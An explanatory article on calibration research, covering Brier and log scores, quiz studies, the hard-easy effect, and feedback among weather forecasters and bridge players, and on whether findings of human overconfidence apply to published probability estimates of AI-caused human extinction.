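# Whether Calibration Findings Carry Over to Estimates of AI-Caused Extinction

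## Calibration, and the inference from measured overconfidence to AI extinction

Calibration is the match between the probabilities people state and how often they turn out to be right. When a well-calibrated person calls things 70% likely, 70% of them happen. Psychologists and meteorologists have studied calibration for decades, mostly with quiz questions, laboratory tasks and forecasts that resolve within a few years. They usually find that people are overconfident, except in weather forecasting. Some writers now apply that finding to a very different question, how likely artificial intelligence is to wipe out humanity. Published estimates range from zero to almost 100%, and nobody can check them against the outcome in time for it to matter. There is disagreement about whether a bias measured on trivia questions is evidence about those estimates.

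### Credence, calibration, discrimination

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, as a measure of how strongly they believe it. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early experiments, starts from the view that a credence describes a state of mind, and that there is no correct probability in the world to compare it with. Researchers can still check whether the claims were true. They gather many claims with known answers, group them by the probability the person stated, and calculate the share of each group that was true. The person is calibrated if 80% of the claims they rated 80% likely are true, and the other groups match in the same way. If only 70% of that group is true, the person is overconfident, which here means only that their stated probabilities are more extreme than their record of being right warrants.

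A made-up example helps. Three forecasters answer the same 200 yes/no questions, and the answer to half of them turns out to be yes. (The last column is an overall error score, lower being better; the formula comes below.)

| Forecaster | Credence in "yes" | Number of questions | Answer was yes | Brier score, all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 200 | 100 | 0.25 |
| Bold | 90% | 100 | 75 | 0.21 |
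| | 10% | 100 | 25 | |
| Toned-down | 75% | 100 | 75 | 0.1875 |
| | 25% | 100 | 25 | |

The bold forecaster gave 100 claims a 90% probability, and 75 of them were true. This is overconfidence, and it also appears at the low end of the scale, where things given a 10% probability happened 25% of the time. The cautious forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are not useful because he lacks discrimination, the skill of giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not (some papers call it resolution). The toned-down forecaster outperforms both by sorting the questions exactly as the bold one does but giving less extreme probabilities.

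Overconfident probabilities can be made less extreme without changing their order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports tests of a standard rescaling of this kind on the probabilities that language models gave to scientific hypotheses. The rescaling brought calibration close to that of specially trained models. By construction, it left discrimination, which is how well the probabilities separate true hypotheses from false ones, unchanged. People recommend roughly the same adjustment when they tell someone with an extreme view about AI to moderate it.

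### Why one claim cannot show it

Calibration is a property of a set of judgments. If somebody gives a claim a 70% probability and it turns out false, they haven't necessarily made a mistake, because 30% of such claims should be false. Lichtenstein and colleagues contrast this with a judge who gives a 70% probability to each of 10,000 independent claims, only 25 of which turn out true.

Most real records contain somewhere between one claim and 10,000. In the 90% row, a calibrated forecaster expects about 90 of 100 independent claims to be true, give or take three or so, and 75 is too far below that to put down to bad luck. If there were only four claims and three were true, the record would show almost nothing, because a calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about a third of the time. Testing more extreme credences requires longer records. At 99.9%, a calibrated person is wrong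 once in a thousand claims, but someone who is wrong once in 200 could easily make 200 such claims without a miss.

Calibration is measured over many forecasts, and an extinction estimate is a single forecast. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay that argues against quoting such figures at all, uses the example of a person who puts AI doom at 30% and argues that no outcome would show that number to be mistaken. This is a little less true of extreme estimates. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone by 2040, and who is alive in 2041, has much better reason to think their method was flawed than to think they were unlucky, though one outcome is still not a measurement of their calibration.

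### Scoring a forecast

A single forecast can still get a score, and two rules do most of the work in this field. Write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not. Over N questions,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

log score = (1/N) Σ −ln(probability given to what happened)

So the log score for one question is −ln p if the thing happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Lower is better on both. (Lichtenstein and colleagues give an older form of the Brier score that adds up the error on both answers, which doubles every figure for a yes/no question.)

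A 95% forecast has a Brier score of (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 if the event happens and (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 if it doesn't. The first row of the table shows this forecast, and the second shows a more extreme one.

| Forecast | Brier, comes true | Brier, fails | Log, comes true | Log, fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.051 | 3.00 |
| 99.99% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

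The Brier score for a single question cannot exceed 1, so it penalizes a miss at 99.99% confidence only slightly more than a miss at 95%. Under the log score, the penalty at 99.99% is about three times the penalty at 95%, and the penalty at 100% is infinite. Anyone who thinks it matters whether a person said "one in a hundred" or "one in a million" about a catastrophe should prefer the log score.

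Under both rules, people get their best expected score by reporting their actual credence. For example, someone whose credence is p and who reports q has an expected Brier score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p.

The Brier score also splits into parts, by a formula that Lichtenstein and colleagues take from the meteorologist Allan Murphy. For the bold forecaster, the even split of the questions contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Poor calibration adds (0.90 − 0.75)² = 0.0225. Discrimination subtracts (0.75 − 0.50)² = 0.0625, which leaves the 0.21 in the table. Toning down the forecaster's probabilities removes only the 0.0225.

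### The inference

The argument that people dispute is short.

1. On questions with known answers, people's extreme credences are too extreme.
2. A credence near 0% or 100% in AI-caused extinction is such a credence.
3. So whoever holds it should moderate it.

This favours neither side of the debate about AI. Cosmos Institute puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did as much as anyone to develop and popularise the worry about AI, at roughly 95–100%, and the investor Marc Andreessen at zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the AI scientist Yann LeCun at below 0.01%. A credence of 0.01% that AI will cause extinction is a credence of 99.99% that it will not, so the first premise applies to very low estimates as well as very high ones. If the bold forecaster's record were the right guide, somebody at 90% on extinction should come down to 75%, and somebody at 10% should go up to 25%. Citing overconfidence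 to reassure people may therefore also raise the estimates of many who were not worried.

Writers have used the argument in both directions. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, applied it to Yudkowsky. By Garfinkel's account, Yudkowsky had predicted that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and lead to human extinction by default (he was about twenty at the time), and that his own small team would build a superhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel sees a tendency to express dramatic views with too much confidence, and advises readers against giving Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom special weight. He acknowledges that he cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. This selection matters a lot, because one could list misses for anybody, and calculating a person's calibration at 90% confidence requires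 every claim they held at that level, including the correct ones.

One participant in *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, instead questions low estimates. He finds it suspicious that superforecasters, people chosen for their high accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments, put the chance of AI extinction at a fraction of a percent. He thinks the future is too uncertain to justify very low or very high figures. In the 2022 tournament described in *The Extinction Tournament*, superforecasters gave 0.4% and domain experts gave 3%.

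One weakness of the argument, whether or not extinction is a special case, is that its first premise is about people in general. Lichtenstein and colleagues call calibration essentially a property of individuals, but most of the results they review pool many people, which can hide large differences between them. Some of those people's estimates may need no correction.

The conclusion also doesn't specify what "moderate" means. In the invented table, half the answers were yes, so moderating an estimate meant moving it towards 50%. If only one in a hundred had been yes, a sensible correction would move estimates towards 1%. Giving a single lottery ticket a one-in-ten-million chance isn't overconfident, because that number comes from counting tickets. People who are nearly certain of survival will say that their estimate is more like the lottery estimate. They may be right, but they need an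 argument for it, and so do people who think extinction is the default outcome.

### Three things "the findings transfer" can mean

Someone who denies that calibration findings transfer to extinction could be denying any of three things, and each calls for its own evidence.

The inference from measured overconfidence to AI extinction estimates requires the bias to carry over, meaning that the same error appears in the new setting. To show this, researchers would have to score the same people, or similar people, in both settings and find their probabilities too extreme in both. If the inference is meant to give a corrected number and not just the direction of the correction, the error must also be about the same size in both settings.

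Forecasting skill carries over if the people who rank higher on short-range questions also rank higher on long-range ones. Testing this means waiting for the long-range questions to resolve. The case for deferring to superforecasters about AI depends on such carry-over, and the two people in the LessWrong dialogue disagree about whether it happens. One argues that success at predicting near-term events is among the most clearly transferable skills for predicting rare ones. The other suspects that the relation may even be negative, because a forecaster who ignores rare shocks scores slightly better in every period without one. The first finds this implausible, since practised forecasters would then have to do worse than novices on long-range questions. It does seem implausible, but only a long-range ranking could settle the question, and neither of them offers one.

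Carry-over of correction means that a remedy learned in one setting works in another. To check for it, researchers train people on one task and then test them on others without further help. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) did this and found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others.

Evidence that calibration carries over to a new subject is not necessarily evidence that discrimination does. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reports a clear example, though it comes from one experiment on language models rather than people. When tested on a scientific domain left out of training, the models stayed calibrated but lost the knowledge they needed to rank hypotheses.

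If no calibration findings carry over to estimates of AI-caused extinction, someone with an extreme credence can't defend it by citing a good forecasting record on other questions, since that record would be as irrelevant as a bad one.

### What sets the extinction question apart

Four features separate the extinction question from the questions on which researchers usually measure calibration.

- It has no precedent. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to count.
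- The horizon is long. The 2022 tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament or XPT, asked about extinction by 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that, because such forecasts cannot be scored for so long, the organisers also had participants predict each other's forecasts, as a stand-in for accuracy.
- There is no feedback. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration. (Language models did the primary drafting of that RAND report, with human researchers checking and revising.) They were writing about when human-level AI will arrive, which is a good deal easier to score than extinction. Concrete evidence may come only when it is too late to use, as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform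 policy* acknowledges.
- Nobody would be left to score a "yes".

The last of these breaks the scoring rules, which a merely distant question does not. Honest reporting was the best strategy under the Brier score because the forecaster faced a penalty in both outcomes. If there is no penalty when everyone is dead, the expected score shrinks to (1 − p)q², which is smallest at q = 0 whatever p is. A forecaster who privately believes 50% therefore does best by answering 0%. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, can safely predict survival since "points won't matter if everybody dies". The defender of the superforecasters in the LessWrong dialogue is not worried, because they had neither money nor points at stake on the question and probably just answered it seriously. This seems a fair reply about motives, but it doesn't make the answers checkable.

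Critics draw three objections from these features. The first is that there is no comparable class of events, so that, in Cosmos Institute's version, superb calibration on elections gives no information about an unprecedented event. The second is that there is no feedback, and people who never see their mistakes cannot become calibrated the way good forecasters did. The third is that people form these beliefs differently: a quiz answer may be a quick feeling about a half-remembered fact, whereas *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out a chain of premises, with a conditional probability for each, and an overall estimate of more than 10% for existential catastrophe by 2070.

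## From quiz questions to forecasts of future events

Most findings about overconfidence come from quizzes in which each question has two possible answers. The smallest change to such a quiz is to ask about events in the next few weeks. The participants, scale and scoring can stay the same, and the only difference is that nobody knows the answers yet. In the 1980s psychologists disagreed about whether the quiz findings hold even for these short-term forecasts. If they don't, it is hard to see how they could apply to estimates of extinction by 2100.

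### The two-alternative quiz

*Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) gives a typical question: is London or New York farther north? The participant picks a city and then states a probability, from 50% to 100%, that the choice is correct. The scale starts at 50% because anyone who thought their answer was probably wrong would switch to the other one. To measure overconfidence, researchers average the stated probabilities and subtract the share of correct answers.

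In a 1977 experiment that Yates and colleagues cite, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that participants' confidence averaged 72.4%, but only 63.8% of their answers were correct, an overconfidence of 8.6 percentage points. The gap widens towards the top of the scale. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that people who say 90% are typically right about 75% of the time. It also cites a 1977 study by Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein, in which people who claimed to be absolutely certain were wrong about 20% of the time and were willing to bet money on their certainty.

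It is less clear what this means for someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will not wipe out humanity. Quiz participants may use "100%" loosely to mean "I'm sure". Some also have to round. The Chinese participants in the study by Yates and colleagues could answer only in steps of ten points, so they couldn't write 97%. They gave 100% for nearly half of their answers, and about 83% of those were correct. But rounding can't fully explain such errors. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) let people write any number between 0.50 and 1.0, and their untrained participants still claimed certainty for 22.4% of the questions and got 15% of those wrong. Even so, someone who deliberately writes 99.99% may be answering more carefully than a student who writes 1.0 next to a quiz question.

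Careless answering doesn't seem to be the cause of overconfidence either. *The Psychology of Confidence*, a report to the US Office of Naval Research from Perceptronics, where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff worked, reviews attempts to eliminate overconfidence by changing the procedure. Researchers raised the stakes and explained at length what a probability is and how they would measure calibration. In one experiment, participants sorted the questions into piles by confidence before giving any numbers. None of these changes had much effect.

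The size of the error depends on who takes the quiz. Yates and colleagues gave the same 29 questions to 62 people in China and 44 in the United States. The median Chinese participant was overconfident by 13.4 points and the median American by 7.2. Yet the two groups had about the same Brier scores, because the Chinese participants were better at discrimination. A group can therefore be worse calibrated without its judgments being worse overall.

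### Hard questions and easy ones

Overconfidence is largest on hard questions, and it shrinks or turns into underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

Early studies of the effect classified a question as hard if many participants got it wrong, and then used the same answers to measure overconfidence. When participants happened to guess badly on a question, this pushed the question into the hard group and also made them look overconfident on it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff avoided the problem in their 1980 experiment by defining difficulty in advance. They used 500 questions that each compared two numbers. Participants had to say which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two historical events came first. The 250 questions with the largest ratios between the two numbers formed the easy half.

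The 35 participants got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones. Twelve of them had no training in judging probabilities. Ten of these twelve were underconfident on the easy half, although the twelve as a group were overconfident on the whole test. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that untrained people would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got about 78% right. From their 1977 experiment, they had estimated this crossover point at about 80%.

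The effect arises because people's confidence falls more slowly than their accuracy as questions get harder. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured this by dividing the change in average confidence between the two halves by the change in the share of correct answers. Someone who adjusted perfectly would score 1. The untrained participants averaged 0.37, so when their accuracy fell by ten points, their confidence fell by fewer than four.

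Lichtenstein and Fischhoff point out that this could be a regression effect, which doesn't require people to have an inflated view of themselves. If a person's confidence is only loosely related to how hard a question is, average confidence will vary less than average accuracy, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The scale adds to the problem because the lowest permitted probability is 50%. On a question where everybody is guessing, half the answers are right, so participants can err only by being overconfident.

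The hard-easy effect makes it difficult to apply a single figure for human overconfidence to forecasts about AI. The figure depends on difficulty, which here means how often people get the answer right, not how complicated the subject is. Whether AI will kill everyone within a week and whether it will do so by 2100 are questions about much the same subject, but nearly everyone will get the first one right. The question about 2100 may well be hard, but nobody can check this by counting right answers, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did.

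Their experiment also gives some reason to be careful with advice to moderate. Eight of the participants, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves, were experts on probability judgment or worked with such experts, and all eight had read the research on overconfidence. This group got 75% of the answers right with an average confidence of 68.2%, and every member was underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that the group had overcorrected in their determination not to be overconfident. The group was more sensitive to difficulty than the untrained participants, averaging 0.60 on the same measure, but their calibration scores were not significantly better, even though they knew the direction of the usual error.

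### Searching for reasons

Koriat and colleagues distinguished two possible sources of the error. People might have a reasonable feeling of doubt but translate it badly into a number, in which case a conversion table could correct their answers and might work on any subject. Alternatively, the feeling itself could be wrong because of how people handle evidence. The researchers suspected that people settle on an answer and then think mostly of reasons that support it.

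In one experiment, volunteers recruited through an advertisement in a student newspaper first answered ten questions in the usual way, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For the next ten, they had to write down every reason they could think of for and against each answer, and rate each reason's strength, before choosing. This took about three minutes per question. Overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8 among the 68 people whose answers were usable.

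In a second experiment, 200 people answered 30 ordinary questions and then 30 more on which they had to write down reasons before stating a probability. One group wrote the best reason for the answer they had chosen, another wrote the best reason against it, and the third wrote both.

| What participants wrote | Overconfidence on ordinary questions | Overconfidence with written reasons |
|---|---|---|
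| All reasons for and against both answers (experiment 1) | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| One reason for the chosen answer | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One reason against it | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One reason of each kind | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Writing a supporting reason had almost no effect, presumably because people were already thinking of one. Writing a contrary reason helped a little, but people found it hard. Koriat and colleagues dropped 11 of the 66 people in that group from the analysis because those 11 had written only or mostly supporting reasons.

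The reasons people wrote in the first experiment are perhaps better evidence for the theory than the table is. The stronger the first reason a person gave for their chosen answer, the more confident they were, with a correlation of 0.66. The strength of the first reason for the rejected answer, or against the chosen one, had a correlation of about zero with confidence. People seemed to give little weight to evidence against their answer when deciding how sure to be about a particular question.

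The evidence that writing contrary reasons improves calibration is weaker than its reputation suggests. In the second experiment, writing them significantly improved the calibration part of the Brier score, but the drop in overall overconfidence from 7.4 to 5.2 points could have been chance. Koriat and colleagues then had another 44 people write one reason for each answer before choosing, and found no improvement. Perceptronics describes a later experiment by Ruth Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein in which listing supporting and contradicting reasons did not improve calibration.

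Even in the first experiment, lower confidence explains only part of the large drop in overconfidence. Average confidence fell by 2.3 points, from 72.0% to 69.7%, while the share of correct answers rose by 4.0 points, from 62.9% to 66.9%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from better answers, although the rise in correct answers was not statistically significant by itself. If the rise was real, making people think about the other side improved their answers, which adjusting their confidence numbers could not have done.

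### Questions that mislead

In 1991 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues offered a rival explanation. They argued that participants may know quite well how reliable their rules of thumb are, and look overconfident because researchers choose too many questions on which those rules fail. The question about London and New York is a good example. Cold winters are generally a decent sign that a city is farther north, and New York has colder winters than London, so somebody who relies on this rule will wrongly choose New York.

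A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of questions can matter. Suppose a person is asked which of two cities is larger and always picks the one they have heard more about. This works for 80% of all pairs of cities, and the person knows it, so they always say they are 80% sure. On 40 pairs drawn at random, they can expect to get 32 right, which is perfect calibration. Now suppose a quiz writer who prefers surprising answers replaces four of those 32 pairs with four in which the better-known city is smaller. The person gets 28 right, or 70%, and still says 80%. They now appear overconfident by ten percentage points, slightly more than Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1977, although their judgment has not changed.

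| | Pairs where the rule works | Pairs where it fails | Correct | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 32 | 8 | 80% | 80% |
| Four pairs swapped | 28 | 12 | 70% | 80% |

The same mechanism could produce much of the hard-easy effect in the early studies. When a usually reliable rule fails on a question, many people answer wrongly while feeling fairly sure. If researchers define hard questions by the number of wrong answers, such questions end up in the hard group.

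The standard material included some misleading questions. Koriat and colleagues took their questions from the pool that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used in 1977, and the share of people who had answered each one correctly ranged from 32% to 97%. Guessing would give 50%, so a question that only 32% answered correctly must have drawn most people towards the wrong answer.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues, and the Swedish psychologist Peter Juslin, argued that overconfidence largely disappears when researchers draw their questions at random from a defined set, such as all pairs of a country's large cities. Other researchers replied that some of it survives random sampling. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 experiment, which predates this argument, gives them some support. Secretaries picked the questions from almanacs and were told to avoid deceptive ones that most people would get wrong. Eleven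 of the twelve untrained participants were still overconfident, and the average for the whole group was 5.7 points. This is less than the 8.6 points from 1977, as one would expect if misleading questions had inflated the older figure, but the test was also somewhat easier, which would reduce overconfidence too. The questions were also hand-picked rather than randomly sampled, and twelve people is a small group. The choice of questions probably accounts for part of the error but not all of it.

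Whether the bias carries over depends largely on which explanation is right. If people become overconfident because they collect reasons for what they have already concluded, they should do the same when they think about elections or AI. If quiz writers created the error, there is no bias to carry over. Forecasts help to separate the two explanations, because somebody who writes a question about next month's election doesn't know the answer. They can choose a close race, but they can't deliberately choose one that the favourite will lose.

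### Predictions for the coming month

George Wright, a psychologist working in England, held that judging the future differs psychologically from judging whether one's own knowledge is correct. He concluded that results from general-knowledge quizzes would not generalise to real decisions, which involve uncertainty about the future. His distinction has some merit, because someone asked whether the Sabines were Roman may have once read the answer, while someone predicting an election has no answer to remember because the election hasn't happened.

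This difference could raise or lower people's confidence, and Perceptronics gives an argument for each. People may feel that they ought to know a fact from an almanac, and so claim more confidence than they have. Or they may worry that the researcher, who knows the answer, will catch them exaggerating, and so claim less.

One early experiment seemed to support Wright's view, since its participants were less overconfident about future events than about past ones. Fischhoff's group objected that the future events were also easier to get right. Because of the hard-easy effect, easier questions should produce less overconfidence whether the events are past or future, so the experiment could not show that people were less overconfident because the events were in the future. Fischhoff's group did not name the experiment, but it was probably one that Wright had published with a colleague.

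Fischhoff and MacGregor tried to remove this problem in *Subjective confidence in forecasts* (1982). In three experiments, they asked people to predict events that would be settled within a month, such as elections and sporting contests, and to rate their confidence in each prediction. Once the results were in, they calculated how hard the predictions had been and compared them with answers to questions of similar difficulty from their large collection of earlier quiz data. They found almost no difference in how people had used the probability scale or in how well they had done. In both settings, people were more often right when they were more confident, but the increase was too small, with a doubling of confidence accompanying perhaps a 50% increase in knowledge.

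The only difference the group noticed was that more people than usual never said they were 100% certain of a forecast. These people were less overconfident than the rest, and their greater knowledge did not fully explain the gap. The group looked for the same pattern in its quiz experiments and got mixed results, though people who avoided 100% were never more overconfident than people who used it.

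Fischhoff and MacGregor's result is the best evidence in this dispute that the bias carries over from quiz questions to forecasts. It is also evidence that misleading questions are not the whole explanation, since nobody could have chosen the forecast questions for their surprising outcomes. But the quiz answers came from an existing collection, so the comparison is between different groups of people and does not show that a person who is overconfident about history is also overconfident about elections.

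Similar results also don't prove that people arrive at their answers in a similar way, although Fischhoff and MacGregor drew that conclusion. Two different mental processes could produce the same amount of overconfidence. This hardly matters for correcting election forecasts, because researchers can measure the error directly and adjust for it. It matters much more for estimates of extinction, where nobody can measure the error. Anyone who expects the same bias there needs a reason to think it extends beyond the cases researchers have scored, and the most natural reason would be that people form both kinds of estimate in the same way. So Wright's claim about psychological processes could be a serious objection to the inference about AI even if it is irrelevant to forecasts of next month's elections.

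Fischhoff and MacGregor did not persuade their opponents, and Wright and Peter Ayton published a response in 1986. The dispute also concerned a fairly small step, from quiz questions to forecasts of events such as elections and sporting contests. These events happen often, so forecasters had many past cases to consider and could find out within weeks whether they had been right.

### The same people on quizzes and basketball

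Comparing groups doesn't show whether the individuals who do badly in one setting also do badly in the other. To address this, Ronis and Yates (1987), in *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, had the same people assign probabilities to the answers to general-knowledge questions and to the outcomes of basketball games.

People chose the right answer on the quiz more often than they picked the winner of a game, and their probabilities were more accurate overall on the quiz. But they were also more overconfident and more poorly calibrated on the quiz, and their probabilities contained more of what Ronis and Yates call scatter, which is variation unrelated to whether an answer was right.

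The hard-easy effect would lead one to expect the opposite, with people more overconfident about the basketball games because they were harder. Fischhoff's objection to the earlier experiment also doesn't work here, since the quiz was easier and still produced the larger error. Something about the quiz made people more overconfident than its difficulty can explain. Misleading questions are an obvious candidate, because a quiz, unlike a basketball schedule, can contain too many of them. Wright's idea that people think differently about the future would also fit. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and basketball is only one kind of future event. Sports fans who have watched many games may have a much better sense of how often favourites lose than of how often their own memory is wrong.

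These people were less overconfident about basketball than on the quiz, which complicates the inference about AI. Lowering their confidence about basketball by the number of points they were overconfident on the quiz would have left them underconfident. If a correction taken from a quiz can fail for games a short time away, anyone who wants to apply such a correction to extinction has to explain why its size should be right there. The weaker claim that people are usually overconfident to some degree holds up better in this dispute, mainly because of Fischhoff and MacGregor's experiments.

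Ronis and Yates also found that individuals were substantially consistent in how confident they were. Those who gave high probabilities on the quiz tended to give high probabilities on basketball. Individuals were only weakly consistent in the other components of good judgment.

Someone who gives bold answers on a general-knowledge quiz will probably give bold answers about basketball, and perhaps about AI. But whether they are overconfident also depends on how often they are right, and a bold person who knows a lot about basketball may be right to be confident there. Critics who point to a person's confident mistakes on other subjects therefore have some evidence that the person habitually states extreme numbers, but weaker evidence that any particular extreme number is wrong.

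The weak consistency is also a problem for people who cite a forecaster's good record as a reason to trust their extinction estimate. In this experiment, people's quiz performance was a poor guide to the quality of their judgments about basketball, even though both tasks had the same researchers and the same kind of scale. Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence of skill than quizzes, because participants predict many real events over a longer period. But Ronis and Yates give little reason to assume that this skill would carry over to a subject as distant as extinction.

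How researchers ask a question can also change the answer. Ronis and Yates used three methods of eliciting probabilities. When the method gave participants an irrelevant cue, they were more confident and more overconfident, and their calibration was worse. So part of the overconfidence in a set of estimates can come from the questionnaire, and a correction that works for one way of asking may be wrong for another.

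## Feedback: weather forecasters, bridge players and calibration courses

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception to the rule that people are overconfident, and they learn the next day whether it rained. Nobody who estimates the chance of extinction by 2100 gets such feedback. Critics of these estimates often point to this lack of feedback, which could mean either of two things. If people need feedback to become calibrated, an extreme estimate made without it is probably too extreme, and whoever holds it should moderate it. Or the lack of feedback may mean only that nobody knows the size or direction of the error, in which case there is no particular reason to moderate the estimate.

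### Rain, temperature and bridge

The US National Weather Service started giving the public a probability of rain in 1965. Twelve years later, Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from several American programmes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. ("Reliable" is the meteorologists' word for calibrated.)

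With daily forecasts, an error shows up quickly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain twice a week, and it rains on only 75% of those days. After 20 weeks, about 30 of these 40 forecasts have come true, whereas a calibrated forecaster would expect 36, give or take two. This is good evidence of a problem. Somebody who made one such forecast a year, each about an event ten years away, would need about 50 years to collect the same evidence.

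Good feedback doesn't guarantee calibration, even among professionals. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, studied four forecasters at the Weather Service's Denver office, who averaged 26 years of forecasting experience and almost six years of stating probabilities. Two of them gave ranges of any width that they thought had a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the day's high or low. The other two stated the probability that the temperature would fall within fixed ranges of 5°F and 9°F. The first pair's ranges contained the temperature almost exactly as often as they had said, but the second pair's probabilities were on average considerably too high.

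All four forecasters predicted the same city's weather and could check the thermometer the next day. Only two people used each format, so the first pair may simply have been better forecasters. But if the format made the difference, years of practice with rain probabilities were enough to make one kind of temperature forecast well calibrated but not another.

Bridge players also get feedback within minutes. A pair bids for a contract, which is a promise to win a certain number of tricks, and then plays the hand to see whether they can keep it. Keren (1987), in *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge*, asked players how likely the final contract was to succeed. The experts were very well calibrated and the amateurs were overconfident. This fits the idea that people learn calibration from feedback, since experts have played far more hands. But amateurs also see whether each contract succeeds,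 so feedback can't fully explain the difference. Experts may have more talent for the game or may think about probabilities more carefully.

In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted their results before each session and learned their actual results afterwards. Their predictions were overconfident, even though they knew how good they were compared with others and remembered their past results without bias. This doesn't contradict Keren, because the players were too optimistic about their scores rather than too extreme in their probabilities. But it shows that people can receive feedback, remember it correctly and still not use it in their predictions.

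### Professions with poor feedback

If missing feedback generally caused overconfidence, professionals who rarely learn how their judgments turned out should be overconfident, and many are. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) cites studies that found overconfidence in clinicians making diagnoses and in cancer specialists predicting the results of clinical trials. By contrast, the well-calibrated groups it lists (weather forecasters, experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors) all get prompt feedback.

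Intelligence analysts don't fit the pattern as well. They rarely get prompt or thorough feedback, if they get any. An early study found that American analysts were slightly but consistently overconfident in their military forecasts. But when David Mandel and Alan Barnes analysed more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts, they found underconfidence, which was strongest when analysts were probably under the most pressure to answer for their judgments. Analysts may hedge to avoid blame, because a forecast of 70% is easier to defend than one of 95% if the event doesn't happen. If the questions were easy, the hard-easy effect may also have contributed.

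So a lack of feedback can leave people underconfident when something else pushes their numbers towards the middle. People who publish estimates of AI-caused extinction also have reputations to protect. A researcher may prefer 5% to 60% because colleagues would find 60% embarrassing, while a well-known pessimist may find it hard to lower their estimate to 60%. It isn't obvious which of these pressures is stronger, and they don't all push towards the extremes.

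### The conditions for skilled intuition

Daniel Kahneman documented errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied how experts such as fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to map their disagreements and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuitive judgments are skilled only when the environment contains valid cues, meaning signs that correlate with the outcome, and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them.

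An experienced nurse can often tell that a newborn is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, because there are early signs and she has seen many sick infants. A stock trader also has plenty of practice but probably no valid cues, because a share's price should already reflect any public information that would predict it. The cues don't have to be perfect. Kahneman and Klein count poker and bridge as favourable environments, because a skilled player learns to recognise good bets even though some of them lose.

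People disagree about whether the extinction question meets the first condition. Kahneman and Klein place long-term political forecasting among the cases that fail it, and say that large-scale historical developments are too complex to forecast. If humanity's survival depends on what a few governments and companies decide over several decades, forecasting extinction is probably that kind of task. But some people think almost any sufficiently capable AI would pursue goals that conflict with human survival. That would be a strong regularity, and it would make the outcome predictable even if the path to it were not. If they are right, valid cues may exist, though nobody has been able to check which ones they are.

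The extinction question clearly fails the second condition. Chess masters need something like 10,000 hours of practice, while forecasters have no cases of human extinction to learn from. They can practise on related questions that resolve sooner, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year or whether a safety test will fail, but it isn't clear how much this helps. Kahneman and Klein argue that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters do better with temperature and rain than with hail. Extinction is a harder case than hail, because forecasters can at least check whether hail fell.

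Some feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself. Because his predictions kept coming true, the feedback gave him good reason to trust his intuitions.

The closest thing to feedback about extinction is humanity's survival so far, which could also mislead people. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. The first estimate implies a chance of about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) that humanity survives the next 50 years, and the second implies about 99.5% (0.9999⁵⁰). Fifty years of survival would therefore be only about 1.6 times as likely under the second estimate as under the first. That would be weak evidence against an estimate a hundred times higher, even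 though being right 50 years in a row feels like an excellent record.

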